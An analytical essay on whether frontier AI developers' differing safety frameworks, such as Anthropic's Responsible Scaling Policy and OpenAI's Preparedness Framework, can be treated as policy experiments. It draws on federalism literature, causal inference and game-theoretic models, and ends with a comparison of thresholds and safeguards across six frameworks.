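# Do the differing safety frameworks of frontier AI developers work as policy experiments?

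## The frameworks and the claim that they are experiments

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which one of these companies sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined catastrophic risks as risks of large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

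By the end of 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, and no two are the same. They differ in the level of danger at which a company must act, in the protections it promises and in who decides. Some of the people who wrote or promoted the frameworks think this variety is useful because companies can try out different rules on themselves, outsiders can watch how the rules work, and legislators can later write the better ones into law. This view treats the frameworks as a policy experiment, in which people can use the differences between policies to infer what the policies cause. It is much less clear that anyone can draw such inferences from the frameworks.

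### One commitment, from threshold to decision

Most frameworks centre on an if-then commitment. The company promises that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, specified safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay release or even development if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer on such commitments, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), while a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Its worked example, about chemical and biological weapons, is his own but overlaps heavily with what several companies have adopted.

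It starts from an account of how harm could occur. Some of these weapons need only a modest budget and materials that are not especially hard to get, so the main obstacle for most people is a lack of expertise. Few people have the expertise, and very few of those want to use it for mass killing. A model that could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and troubleshooting from photographs of the work, would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model.

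The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In his example, a model reaches it when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

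The direct test of whether a model can help novices produce a weapon would be to give them a laboratory and the model and see whether they succeed. Nobody can do this, so developers have to approximate it. They can ask volunteers to carry out the hardest steps with a harmless substitute organism, which is informative but slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, find out where people get stuck, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. When Karnofsky wrote, developers most often used the cheapest method, which is to ask the model biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real task.

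A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but passing does not show that it would make one. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly or denying it tools, or overrate it because it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when tests suggest the model is near the threshold, before anyone can show that it has crossed it.

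A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse, theft or uncontrolled behaviour of a model less likely. This commitment needs two kinds. The first keeps users from getting the dangerous help. The developer trains the model to refuse, uses other AI systems to watch for harmful requests, or tries to remove the knowledge from the model. A "red team" then tries to break these protections, and the developer considers them sufficient only if the team fails. The second kind protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can train the model to stop refusing.

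In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, which it may do if both kinds of safeguard are in place. Under Karnofsky's version, if they are not in place, it may neither release nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as warning signs appear.

In 2025 several companies reached this point with real models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that they released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is how the buffer is meant to work, but it also means the companies acted without establishing whether the models had crossed the line, which will matter for anyone who wants to learn from the episode where the line should be.

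A framework adds procedures to such commitments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has compared the frameworks since 2024. The December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* divides them into nine parts and counts how many of the twelve frameworks contain each.

| Part | What the developer sets out | Frameworks containing it |
|---|---|---|
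| Capability thresholds | Capabilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions under which it will stop a release | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions under which it will stop building | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Efforts to avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
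| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Three companies, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, have no capability thresholds in METR's sense, so their documents lack the "if" of an if-then commitment. Among the nine that have them, the wording varies enough that a model could meet OpenAI's test but not Google DeepMind's, or the reverse. For its "High" biological threshold, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether the model's help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

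### From one policy to twelve

The design came from METR, which was called ARC Evals in 2023. It helped Anthropic write the first policy, which the company published on 19 September 2023. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2023) described a set of AI Safety Levels modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Level 1 covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2, where a system shows early signs of dangerous capability but gives no more useful information than a search engine would. At level 3, a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows some low-level ability to act on its own. The company put off defining level 4.

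Anthropic acknowledged that the scheme meant temporarily pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. It hoped that other developers would adopt similar schemes and compete to solve safety problems, because they would have to solve them to keep building. It called the commitments its "current best guess" and predicted that it would need to correct course.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a document marked "Beta", which it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its framework in the spring of 2024 and called it exploratory. That first version listed thresholds and safeguards but did not match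 them, so the company would decide case by case which safeguards a capability required.

Governments then turned a practice of three companies into an expectation for the industry. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The commitments specified much of what a framework should contain, including thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, an account of how safeguards would keep risks below them, and a process for what to do if they could not, up to not developing the model at all. Companies could change their approaches as the science developed, provided they published the changes and the reasons. If they followed this rule fully, there would be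 a public record of what each company tried and why it stopped.

Four more companies joined later. Of the twenty signatories, twelve had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named six that had not, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one for AI that runs on its devices.

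Most changes in 2026 have been new documents from the same companies, which still number about twelve. In May, OpenAI (2026) supplemented its older Preparedness Framework with a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five dated between February and July 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks. It found none at Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

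### The claim in its advocates' words

Anthropic gave the shortest statement of the experiment claim in late 2024, when it wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that responsible scaling policies are "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it". After a year of running its own policy, Anthropic was convinced that a developer could comply with one and stay competitive. It concluded from the experience that legislators should require developers to publish such policies and their test results, give developers reasons to make the policies good, and keep the rules simple.

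In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify any company's adherence to its framework or the results of tests run under it. Outsiders could read a framework but could not see how it was applied. The wording of the frameworks is part of the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed all twelve documents, found many commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

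Karnofsky made a longer and more careful case in September 2024, arguing that if-then commitments would help in two ways. They would give developers a plan for which protections they need by when, and they would allow "prototyping, battle-testing, and building consensus around a potential framework for regulation". Developers would try different ways of testing models and judging whether security was good enough, and would learn over time which were practical. In his rough timetable, more institutions would spend one to two years publishing commitments and learning from carrying them out. Industry standards and outside audits would come next, and after perhaps two years regulation would follow, based on commitments that had "proven practical to implement".

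Three months later, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued against waiting for better science first. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents, and drug regulators can demand trials. For AI-assisted weapons, there were no models with the capability to study, no incidents and no statistics, and by the time such evidence existed, the danger might exist too. Mature risk management could take decades. Karnofsky rejects both the view that AI development should wait until then and the view that regulation should. He recommends treating a framework the way a technology company treats a product, by releasing a rough version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks voluntary policies suit this approach better than statutes because a company can revise its policy at any time, while every change to a law means a new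 political fight.

The comparison with products is limited by the kind of feedback each gets. Products improve quickly when users complain, but a rule meant to prevent catastrophe gets plenty of feedback about its cost and inconvenience and almost none about the protection it gives. Revisions may therefore tend to make the rule easier to follow. Karnofsky himself noted that Anthropic made many changes to allow more flexibility after it had experience of carrying out its first policy. Those changes may well have been right, but experience of carrying out a policy cannot show whether the looser version protects as well as the stricter one.

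Others have made narrower versions of the case. In October 2023, Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where ARC Evals began, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies could not replace regulation but made effective regulation more likely. He argued that publishing the policies lets outsiders judge whether they are adequate. OpenAI (2025) reported that it was revising its thresholds and safeguards after a year of real-world testing and expert feedback, and Anthropic (2026) presented the third version of its policy as based on what it had learned.

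The idea that differing policies can serve as experiments is older than AI. In a 1932 dissent, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state may serve as a laboratory and try social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country. Americans have described the states as laboratories ever since. His condition that others not be put at risk does not fit AI developers well, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model could harm people beyond that company's customers.

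Nearly everyone quoted here helped develop the policies they defend. Karnofsky discloses in both articles that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt it. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and he is open about its limits. He expects voluntary commitments to fail against large commercial opportunities, and he wants governments to regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves. He also warns that the commitments may not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years.

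### Three claims and three objections

"Prototype" and "battle-tested" cover at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The most modest version of the claim is that the frameworks show what is feasible, meaning whether a developer can carry out a measure and at what cost. One company can supply this evidence alone. If it tests every major model for help with biological weapons, protects the weights to a stated standard and stays in business, then a company of that size can do those things. Anthropic's report that it had to speed up hiring in security and several other teams to prepare for its next safety level is evidence of feasibility, but it is thin without cost figures.

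A far more ambitious claim is that the frameworks show which measures are effective, meaning that they lower the risks they target. Advocates seldom say this outright. They tend to imply it through their choice of adjectives, as when Karnofsky hopes that experimentation will lead to "practical, protective policies". A trial can show that a policy is practical without showing that it protects anyone. Since nobody can wait for catastrophes and count them, evidence of effectiveness has to rest on a proxy outcome, a measurable substitute for the disaster, such as how well a model's safeguards hold up when skilled people try to break them.

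The remaining claim is political. Advocates say that by writing frameworks, developers build agreement on what the law should require and give legislators tested terms to use. There is already some evidence for this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is harder to establish whether legislators adopted the parts that had worked or simply the parts that were available.

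There are three objections to all this. The first is that the frameworks converged too quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* points out that OpenAI's framework, published three months after Anthropic's, had much the same structure as the outline ARC Evals had just published. The Seoul text then gave every signatory a common list of contents. Twelve documents based on one outline are fewer than twelve independent attempts at the problem, even if METR is right that each has its own approach.

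Another objection is the lack of outcome data. Karnofsky concedes that such data will be missing until dangerous models exist, and no simple measure of success has emerged since. We would expect a year without a catastrophe under a good framework, but also under a useless one if the models could not yet cause a catastrophe or nobody tried to use them to cause one.

Critics can also object that no one can observe what would have happened to the same developer, or the same risk, under another policy. Each company chose its own framework, and companies also differ in size, products, customers and willingness to publish their models' weights. If the developer with the strictest framework had the fewest serious incidents, the rules might have prevented incidents, or cautious managers might have both adopted strict rules and avoided incidents in other ways. The comparison alone could not distinguish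 between these explanations.

Evidence about feasibility holds up fairly well against these objections, because researchers can gather it without counting catastrophes or comparing companies. All three objections apply to claims about effectiveness. Convergence affects the claim about agreement differently, since the similarity that leaves researchers with little to compare also makes the frameworks easy to turn into a common law. But if companies agreed by copying an early draft before anyone had results, legislators can learn from their agreement what the industry is prepared to accept and very little about whether it works.

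## What theory says makes policy differences informative

Suppose one developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, another tests once a year, and a legislator wants to know which interval to require. Comparing the two companies can help answer that only if four conditions hold.

Policy differences are informative only if each company has a definite policy and follows it, and a published framework may not specify one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines what OpenAI's document permits as well as what it appears to promise, and concludes that it guarantees no particular practice for reducing risk. For example, the framework allows the chief executive to override safety recommendations. Two companies could adopt the same text word for word and behave differently, so comparing it with Google DeepMind's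 text still requires finding out what each company did.

Someone must also measure the outcome the same way at both companies. If one company counts every successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) as an incident and the other counts only jailbreaks that led to harm, their totals are not comparable.

Learning from policy differences also requires a stand-in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same developer under another policy. The stand-in could be a different developer or the same one at an earlier date, but neither is ideal. For example, a developer's models were weaker a year ago, and fewer people were trying to misuse them.

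The hardest condition to meet is that a company's policy must not depend on how risky the company is, or on anything else that affects the risk. In a drug trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups are alike on average even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Frontier developers choose their own frameworks, so their policies may depend on such factors.

### Two invented developers

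Alder and Birch are two imaginary companies. Alder has cautious managers, a large security staff and a strict framework. Birch has less cautious managers, can't afford a large security staff and has a loose framework. In one year, outsiders count two serious misuse incidents at Alder and eight at Birch. This doesn't show that strict frameworks prevent incidents, because Alder's managers or security staff could also account for the difference.

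But Alder's staff might have watched for suspicious accounts under either framework. If so, Alder would have had two incidents under the loose framework too, and the choice of framework made no difference. Caution and money are confounders, meaning that they influence both the choice of policy and the outcome, so comparing the outcomes attributes their effect to the policy.

Confounding can also hide a policy that works. Suppose instead that Alder's models are far more capable than Birch's and attract more skilled attackers. Alder would have had twelve incidents in a year under a loose framework, and the strict one halves that to six. Birch, with its weaker models, has four. Comparing the two counts makes the strict framework look harmful, even though it prevented six incidents.

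| What is true | Alder, strict framework | Alder, if its framework were loose | Birch, loose framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strict framework has no effect | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| The strict framework halves incidents | 6 | 12 | 4 |

Nobody observes the numbers in the middle column. If there were hundreds of companies, a statistician could estimate these numbers by comparing companies of similar size, caution and capability, but among twelve there are hardly any similar pairs.

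The second row is more worrying for safety frameworks because if-then commitments produce it by design. A developer that keeps such a commitment will have its strongest safeguards where the risk is highest, much as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. A simple comparison will therefore make the safeguards look worse than they are.

### True observations that teach almost nothing

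The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however accurate the observation.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A developer announces that its safeguards meet its own standard. Companies with adequate safeguards make this announcement 99 percent of the time. Companies with inadequate safeguards make it 90 percent of the time, since they wrote the standard, ran the tests and want to release the model. The announcement is therefore 1.1 times as likely (0.99 divided by 0.90) if the safeguards are adequate. Someone who put the chance that they are adequate at 50 percent should raise it only to 52 percent, even though the announcement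 may be sincere and correct.

Now suppose a skilled outside team spends a month trying to break the safeguards and fails. If such a team would fail 80 percent of the time against adequate safeguards and 10 percent of the time against inadequate ones, the ratio is 8, and the same person should raise their estimate from 50 to 89 percent.

An outsider learns far more when a company admits that its safeguards fall short than when it says they are adequate, because companies have so little reason to make the admission unless it is true. On the numbers above, a developer with adequate safeguards says that they fall short 1 percent of the time, and a developer with inadequate safeguards says so 10 percent of the time. That ratio is 0.1, so an admission lowers the estimated probability that the safeguards are adequate from 50 percent to 9 percent.

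Many weak observations can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose twelve companies used the same kind of safeguard and each announced that it was adequate. If each announcement had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would be about 3, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 76 percent. But the companies share motives and testing methods, so whatever misleads one of them probably misleads the others, and the twelfth announcement adds much less than the first. A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, with a ratio near 1, because catastrophes would be rare under either policy.

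Confounding also pushes the ratio towards 1. Two incidents at Alder and eight at Birch are roughly as probable if the strict framework is useless as if it works.

### From the gold standard to tin

Few real policies meet all four conditions, but governments have presumably still learned something from trying them. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen (2018) treat experimentation in American federalism as a matter of degree. They list six attributes that a policy experiment should have to at least some extent. They place the randomised experiment, often called the gold standard, at the top of their continuum and "tin-standard experiments" near the bottom. Tin-standard experiments have unclear hypotheses, imperfect control of confounders, uneven data and no formal peer review, but Wiseman and Owen still count them as experiments because sometimes nothing better is possible.

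Developers' frameworks have some of the six attributes and lack others.

| Attribute in Wiseman and Owen's list | How far the frameworks have it |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis | Implied (these safeguards keep risk acceptable), but seldom in a form that a result could refute |
| Differing policies | Yes, but they differ in many respects at once |
| Control of confounders | None, since each company chose its own policy |
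| Observation and data | Companies test their models, largely by their own methods |
| Documentation | Companies publish the frameworks, but outsiders see little of how they apply them |
| Repetition and adjustment | Frequent revision, seldom in response to a measured effect on risk |

The frameworks fall a little short of the tin standard as evidence of effectiveness, because tin-standard experiments make some attempt to control for confounders. They are close to what Wiseman and Owen describe as a patchwork of uncoordinated states throwing solutions at problems, which they say "only remotely resembles an experiment". The frameworks do meet the tin standard as evidence of feasibility, because finding out whether a company can test its models every three months, and at what cost, takes honest records more than a control group.

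Their main example of a rigorous experiment is soil conservation. From the late 1920s, the US Department of Agriculture built research stations in farming regions, tried different ways of planting and ploughing, and measured the results. Workers from the Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression-era jobs programme, installed metal vats to collect the soil that washed away, so the researchers could directly measure the erosion they wanted to prevent. The same department ran the stations, chose the treatments and kept the records. AI developers have no comparable way to measure catastrophic misuse, and no single body chooses which safety policies to test or records the results.

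Wiseman and Owen give several reasons why policies that differ by accident teach less than one would expect. If a state's programme differs from its neighbours' in four or five important ways, it is hard to tell which difference matters. The frameworks have this problem too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they vary in how they define thresholds, how often developers test, how large a buffer they leave and how far their promised measures go, with some including deletion of a model's weights and others only a pause. Policies tried at different times are also hard to compare. A land-use policy may succeed in a boom while a slightly different one fails in a recession a few years later. The same problem would arise in comparing a framework that a company tried on its 2024 models with another that a rival tried on its 2026 models.

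States also differ in population, geography and history. Wiseman and Owen remark that a medical researcher would not choose a laboratory with fifty animals, no two the same. The people who adopt a policy also don't have much reason to collect data on it. They already believe that it works, measurement costs money, and the findings might embarrass them. The article quotes an analyst at the US Environmental Protection Agency who could not see how it would help his career to show that the agency had predicted wrongly three years earlier. A safety team whose company has just released a model on the strength of its safeguards is in much the same position.

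A central manager would ease many of these problems by setting common measures, arranging useful differences and requiring participants to share what they find. American federal agencies have sometimes done this. The Seoul commitments included no common way of measuring results and no plan for who should try what.

### Who does the experimenting

Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, give three reasons for states not to experiment. State governments are short of money, time and expertise. They can free-ride by waiting for another state to try a policy and then copying it if it works. And an official may lose more votes from a failed experiment than they would win from a successful one.

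States still produce plenty of new policies. Tyler and Gerken credit coordinated networks of outside organisations, such as interest groups, activists and funders, which do the research, draft the bills and reward politicians who support them. On their account, these networks run the experiments and use the states as test sites. For example, after Republicans took full control of Iowa's government in the 2016 elections, the state passed a law on public-sector unions that drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group active in many states.

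Money is less of an obstacle for frontier developers, but staff and computing power are still scarce. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most of the safety work only a developer can do requires technical research and a share of a limited computing budget, and suggests that developers could save effort by sharing information. But a company that expects to read its rivals' results has less reason to do its own research. The third obstacle applies fully, because a manager who shows that the company's safeguards fail may delay a product.

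A small network of outside organisations has also done much to shape developers' frameworks, starting with METR's 2023 outline and continuing with guidance and criticism from others. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) draws on a UK government paper on safety processes, a brief on the components of a framework from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body that large US technology companies set up in 2023), an academic grading rubric, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comparison of company policy with government guidance. The Future of Life Institute and another nonprofit, SaferAI, publish ratings of developers.

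This resembles the networks in Tyler and Gerken's account, and has the same weakness. Such groups are good at getting a policy adopted and spreading it, not at finding out whether it works. A template or grading rubric makes documents more complete and more alike, but does not measure outcomes. METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are best placed to do that, because they can test models from several companies by the same methods. However, they cannot tell a company to keep its policy fixed for a year, or assign it a different one.

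### A model of who tries what

Free-riding affects which policies people try as well as how many. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, built a mathematical model of this with two districts, which could be states or countries. Possible policies lie along a line. A health reform, for instance, might be more redistributive or more market-friendly. Each district has a favourite point on the line, and the distance between the two favourites is *h*. There are three stages:

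1. Each district picks a policy, which may or may not be its favourite.
2. Each decides whether to pay a cost *k* to experiment with its policy. An experiment succeeds with probability *p*, and success raises the value of the policy by 1.
3. Both districts see both results, and each adopts one of the two policies.

A district's payoff is 1 if the policy it ends up with has succeeded and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between that policy and its favourite, and minus *k* if it experimented. In the paper's numerical example, *p* is 1/3, *k* is 1/4 and the penalty is the square of the distance. A district on its own would experiment with its favourite policy, because the expected gain of 1/3 exceeds *k*.

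With two districts, each experiment may also help the neighbour, but only if it succeeds and the neighbour's own experiment fails. If both experiment, the chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*), or 2/9. The district that failed can then switch to the policy that worked, though that policy suits it less well because it was designed for someone else. The districts therefore do best jointly by making their experiments more similar, each giving up a little of what it likes so that the other can use its results. In the example, each should move 2/9 of the way towards the other's favourite, so if the favourites are 0.3 apart, the experiments should be about 0.17 apart. Meeting in the middle would be too far, because a district is worse off for leaving its favourite whenever it keeps its own policy, whereas the neighbour benefits only some of the time.

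Left to themselves, the districts do the opposite and move apart. Suppose both had picked the same policy and B was going to experiment. A's own experiment would then make a difference to A only if it succeeded and B's failed. The chance of that is 2/9, or about 0.22, which is less than the cost of 0.25, so A would rather let B experiment alone. Each district foresees this and deters the other from free-riding by picking a policy that the other would dislike copying. "I just don't benefit if you learn from my experiment," Callander told Andrews (2015), who described the work for Stanford's business school. With favourites 0.3 apart, the formulas put the experiments 0.83 apart, five times as far as is best. Each district has moved from its own favourite in the direction away from its neighbour, and both are worse off than if they could agree to stay at their favourites.

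This happens only when the districts are moderately alike. If their favourite policies are more than 0.5 apart, copying is already unattractive enough, and each district experiments with its favourite. If they are less than 0.24 apart, deterring copying would mean moving too far from a favourite policy, so one district experiments while the other waits.

Callander and Harstad then add a central government that cannot tell the districts what to try but, at the third stage, imposes one of their two policies on both. It picks the policy that succeeded or, if both or neither did, the one closer to the views of a median voter, whose exact position nobody knows in advance. This is wasteful after the fact, since a district may have to abandon a policy that worked. But the prospect of a tournament in which the loser has to adopt the winner's policy gives each district another reason to experiment,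 and a reason to choose something moderate. When the districts' favourite policies are 0.3 apart, the gap between their experiments shrinks from 0.83 to 0.56. Once the favourites are more than about 0.41 apart, the experiments move towards each other. Callander's real-world example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which adopted elements of a reform first tried in Massachusetts.

The tournament can help only if each experiment's chance of success, *p*, is below 1/2. When the neighbour is likely to fail, a district that succeeds gets a better policy and also avoids having to adopt the neighbour's failure. When the neighbour is likely to succeed, a district may spend resources on a successful experiment and then see the government choose the other one. The condition is stricter with more participants. In the version with *n* districts, leaving them alone is always better if *n* is at least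 1/*p*. For twelve participants, imposing a common policy could help only if each experiment's chance of success were below 1/12.

### Replication and contrast

Convergence therefore does not by itself mean that companies have failed to learn. In the model, the convergence that helps everyone happens at the first stage, before there are any results. This weakens the objection that companies copied an early outline for their frameworks before anyone knew whether it worked. Copying the outline does no harm if each company then runs its own trial and records the results. If companies copy the text but skip the trial, their twelve similar documents will produce no results to learn from.

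Similar policies provide different evidence from differing ones. When several companies apply the same measure, they replicate it, which shows whether its results depend on the company. For example, testing every three months might be easy for a developer with a large safety team but overwhelm a smaller team. Replication also shows how much outcomes vary by chance, which researchers need to know to judge whether a difference between two companies is large. Wiseman and Owen similarly argue that when a policy spreads to a similar neighbouring state, each adoption is a kind of re-test.

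Comparing companies that use different measures can show whether one measure does better than another. If all twelve companies test every three months, nobody learns what yearly testing would have missed. If they differ in testing, thresholds, buffers and security all at once, nobody can tell which difference mattered. A researcher would learn most from companies that had nearly everything in common and differed in one measure. How much researchers can learn from the frameworks therefore depends less on how similar they are overall than on which parts differ and whether anyone recorded the results.

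### Companies are not districts

Parts of Callander and Harstad's model fit frontier developers well. There are few of them, and each decides what policy to have and how much to spend on trying it out. Each can easily copy what another publishes. Lawmakers may later impose a common rule, and in some places they have begun to.

In one extension of the model, a neighbour can capture only part of the benefit of a successful experiment. This makes free-riding less tempting, and some secrecy can leave both districts better off. Outside researchers, however, need transparency because they can learn only from results they can see. The model's solution is for the copier to pay the inventor, which under the right conditions produces the best joint outcome without a central government, but the frameworks contain no such arrangement.

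The basic model also assumes that a district does not care whether its neighbour copies it, but competing companies do care. A developer that spends heavily on testing is at a disadvantage until its rivals spend as much, so it has a reason to want them to copy its framework. A developer that finds a cheaper or less intrusive safeguard may prefer to keep it to itself. Another extension adds a benefit when both districts end up with the same policy, and policies can then converge without a government imposing it. That may explain the similarity of the frameworks better than the tournament does.

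In the model, a failed experiment hurts only the district that ran it. This is often untrue even of American states. *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*, by Golden and Levinson, gives the example of Colorado, whose neighbours sued over cannabis crossing the border after it legalised sales. Among AI developers, spillovers also distort the measurements. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, would each have had five incidents under loose frameworks. Alder adopts a strict one, and three of the people it turns away cause incidents with Birch's model instead. Alder now has two incidents and Birch has eight. Alder's framework did cause the fall in its own incidents, but the total is still ten.

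The assumption that fits worst is that everyone can see, at the third stage, which experiments succeeded. This is nearly true for feasibility, since a company knows whether it tested on schedule and what that cost, and can say so. For effectiveness it is false unless someone finds a good proxy outcome. A government that cannot tell which policy worked is in the same position as one that sees both succeed or both fail, and in the model it then picks the policy closer to the median voter. If each district expects its policy to be picked half the time, its expected gain from an experiment is half of 1/3, or about 0.17. An experiment costs 0.25, so neither district would run one, though each would still have good reason to write the policy that the government will like best.

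## What comparing the texts shows about difference and convergence

Half of the twelve frameworks contain all nine parts that METR counts, so the frameworks look much alike from their headings alone. Researchers who hope to learn from the differences have to read the text under each heading.

### Six frameworks on five questions

Companies revise these documents often, so a comparison needs dates. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's is at version 3.1, from April 2026, which adds a new kind of capability level in some areas to the version announced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. The old text,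 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was still in use two weeks later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

The table compares these three frameworks with those of Meta, xAI and Cohere, which differ from them most clearly. The entries for Meta, xAI and Cohere are based on the texts that METR and the nonprofit SaferAI examined in 2025. SaferAI's analysis appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

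| Developer | Biological-weapons threshold | AI research threshold | Safeguards | Who decides | Would development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with, say, a science degree to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | Weapons: filters, vetted access, bug bounties, security. Research: logs of all critical development work, new security projects | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Promised only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
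| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, to create a known threat | High: like giving each researcher a mid-career engineer. Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Weapons: security, plus misuse safeguards before release. Research: security | Leadership, advised by a safety group; a board committee can reverse it | Yes, at the Critical level |
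| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm at severe scale | Substantially speeds up AI research compared with historical rates | A recommended security level; misuse measures it "may" use | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | It has a condition, but a weak one |
| Meta | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario such as small, unskilled groups doing complex laboratory work | None | At the critical level, access for a few experts only | A leadership team | Yes, if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
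| xAI | A level of harm (over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), with no specific capability level | None | Refusals and monitoring, at no particular level | Unclear | It "may" shut a system down temporarily |
| Cohere | None | None | General measures, at no particular level | Chief scientist, by delegation | No condition |

On biological weapons, most developers worry about a model helping similar kinds of non-experts. Anthropic describes someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, OpenAI someone with a basic relevant background, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, someone with only introductory biology. Several developers add a higher threshold for experts and new weapons. Anthropic rewrote its higher threshold in May 2026 to cover a model that a team with millions of dollars could use in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design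 a weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level covers something similar, as well as a model that could do the entire job with laboratory equipment and no human help.

The frameworks differ much more in what they compare a model with. Suppose a developer finds that its new model helps novices a great deal, but no more than a rival's model that anyone can already download. The new model crosses OpenAI's threshold because it helps much more than the tools of 2021 did. It does not reach Meta's critical threshold, because it does not uniquely enable anything. OpenAI and Meta would therefore have different obligations for the same model with the same test results.

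The thresholds for AI research differ even in what they measure. OpenAI's High level depends on how much help each researcher gets. Anthropic looks at whether models could replace its researchers entirely, at no more than five times the cost, or whether overall progress has doubled. At some company, AI might do much of the engineering while progress is no faster than before, perhaps because the supply of computing power is growing more slowly. That company could be past OpenAI's High level. Anthropic's latest revision addresses almost exactly this case, and Anthropic would not count it as "dramatic acceleration" even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend seems more likely to continue than to speed up.

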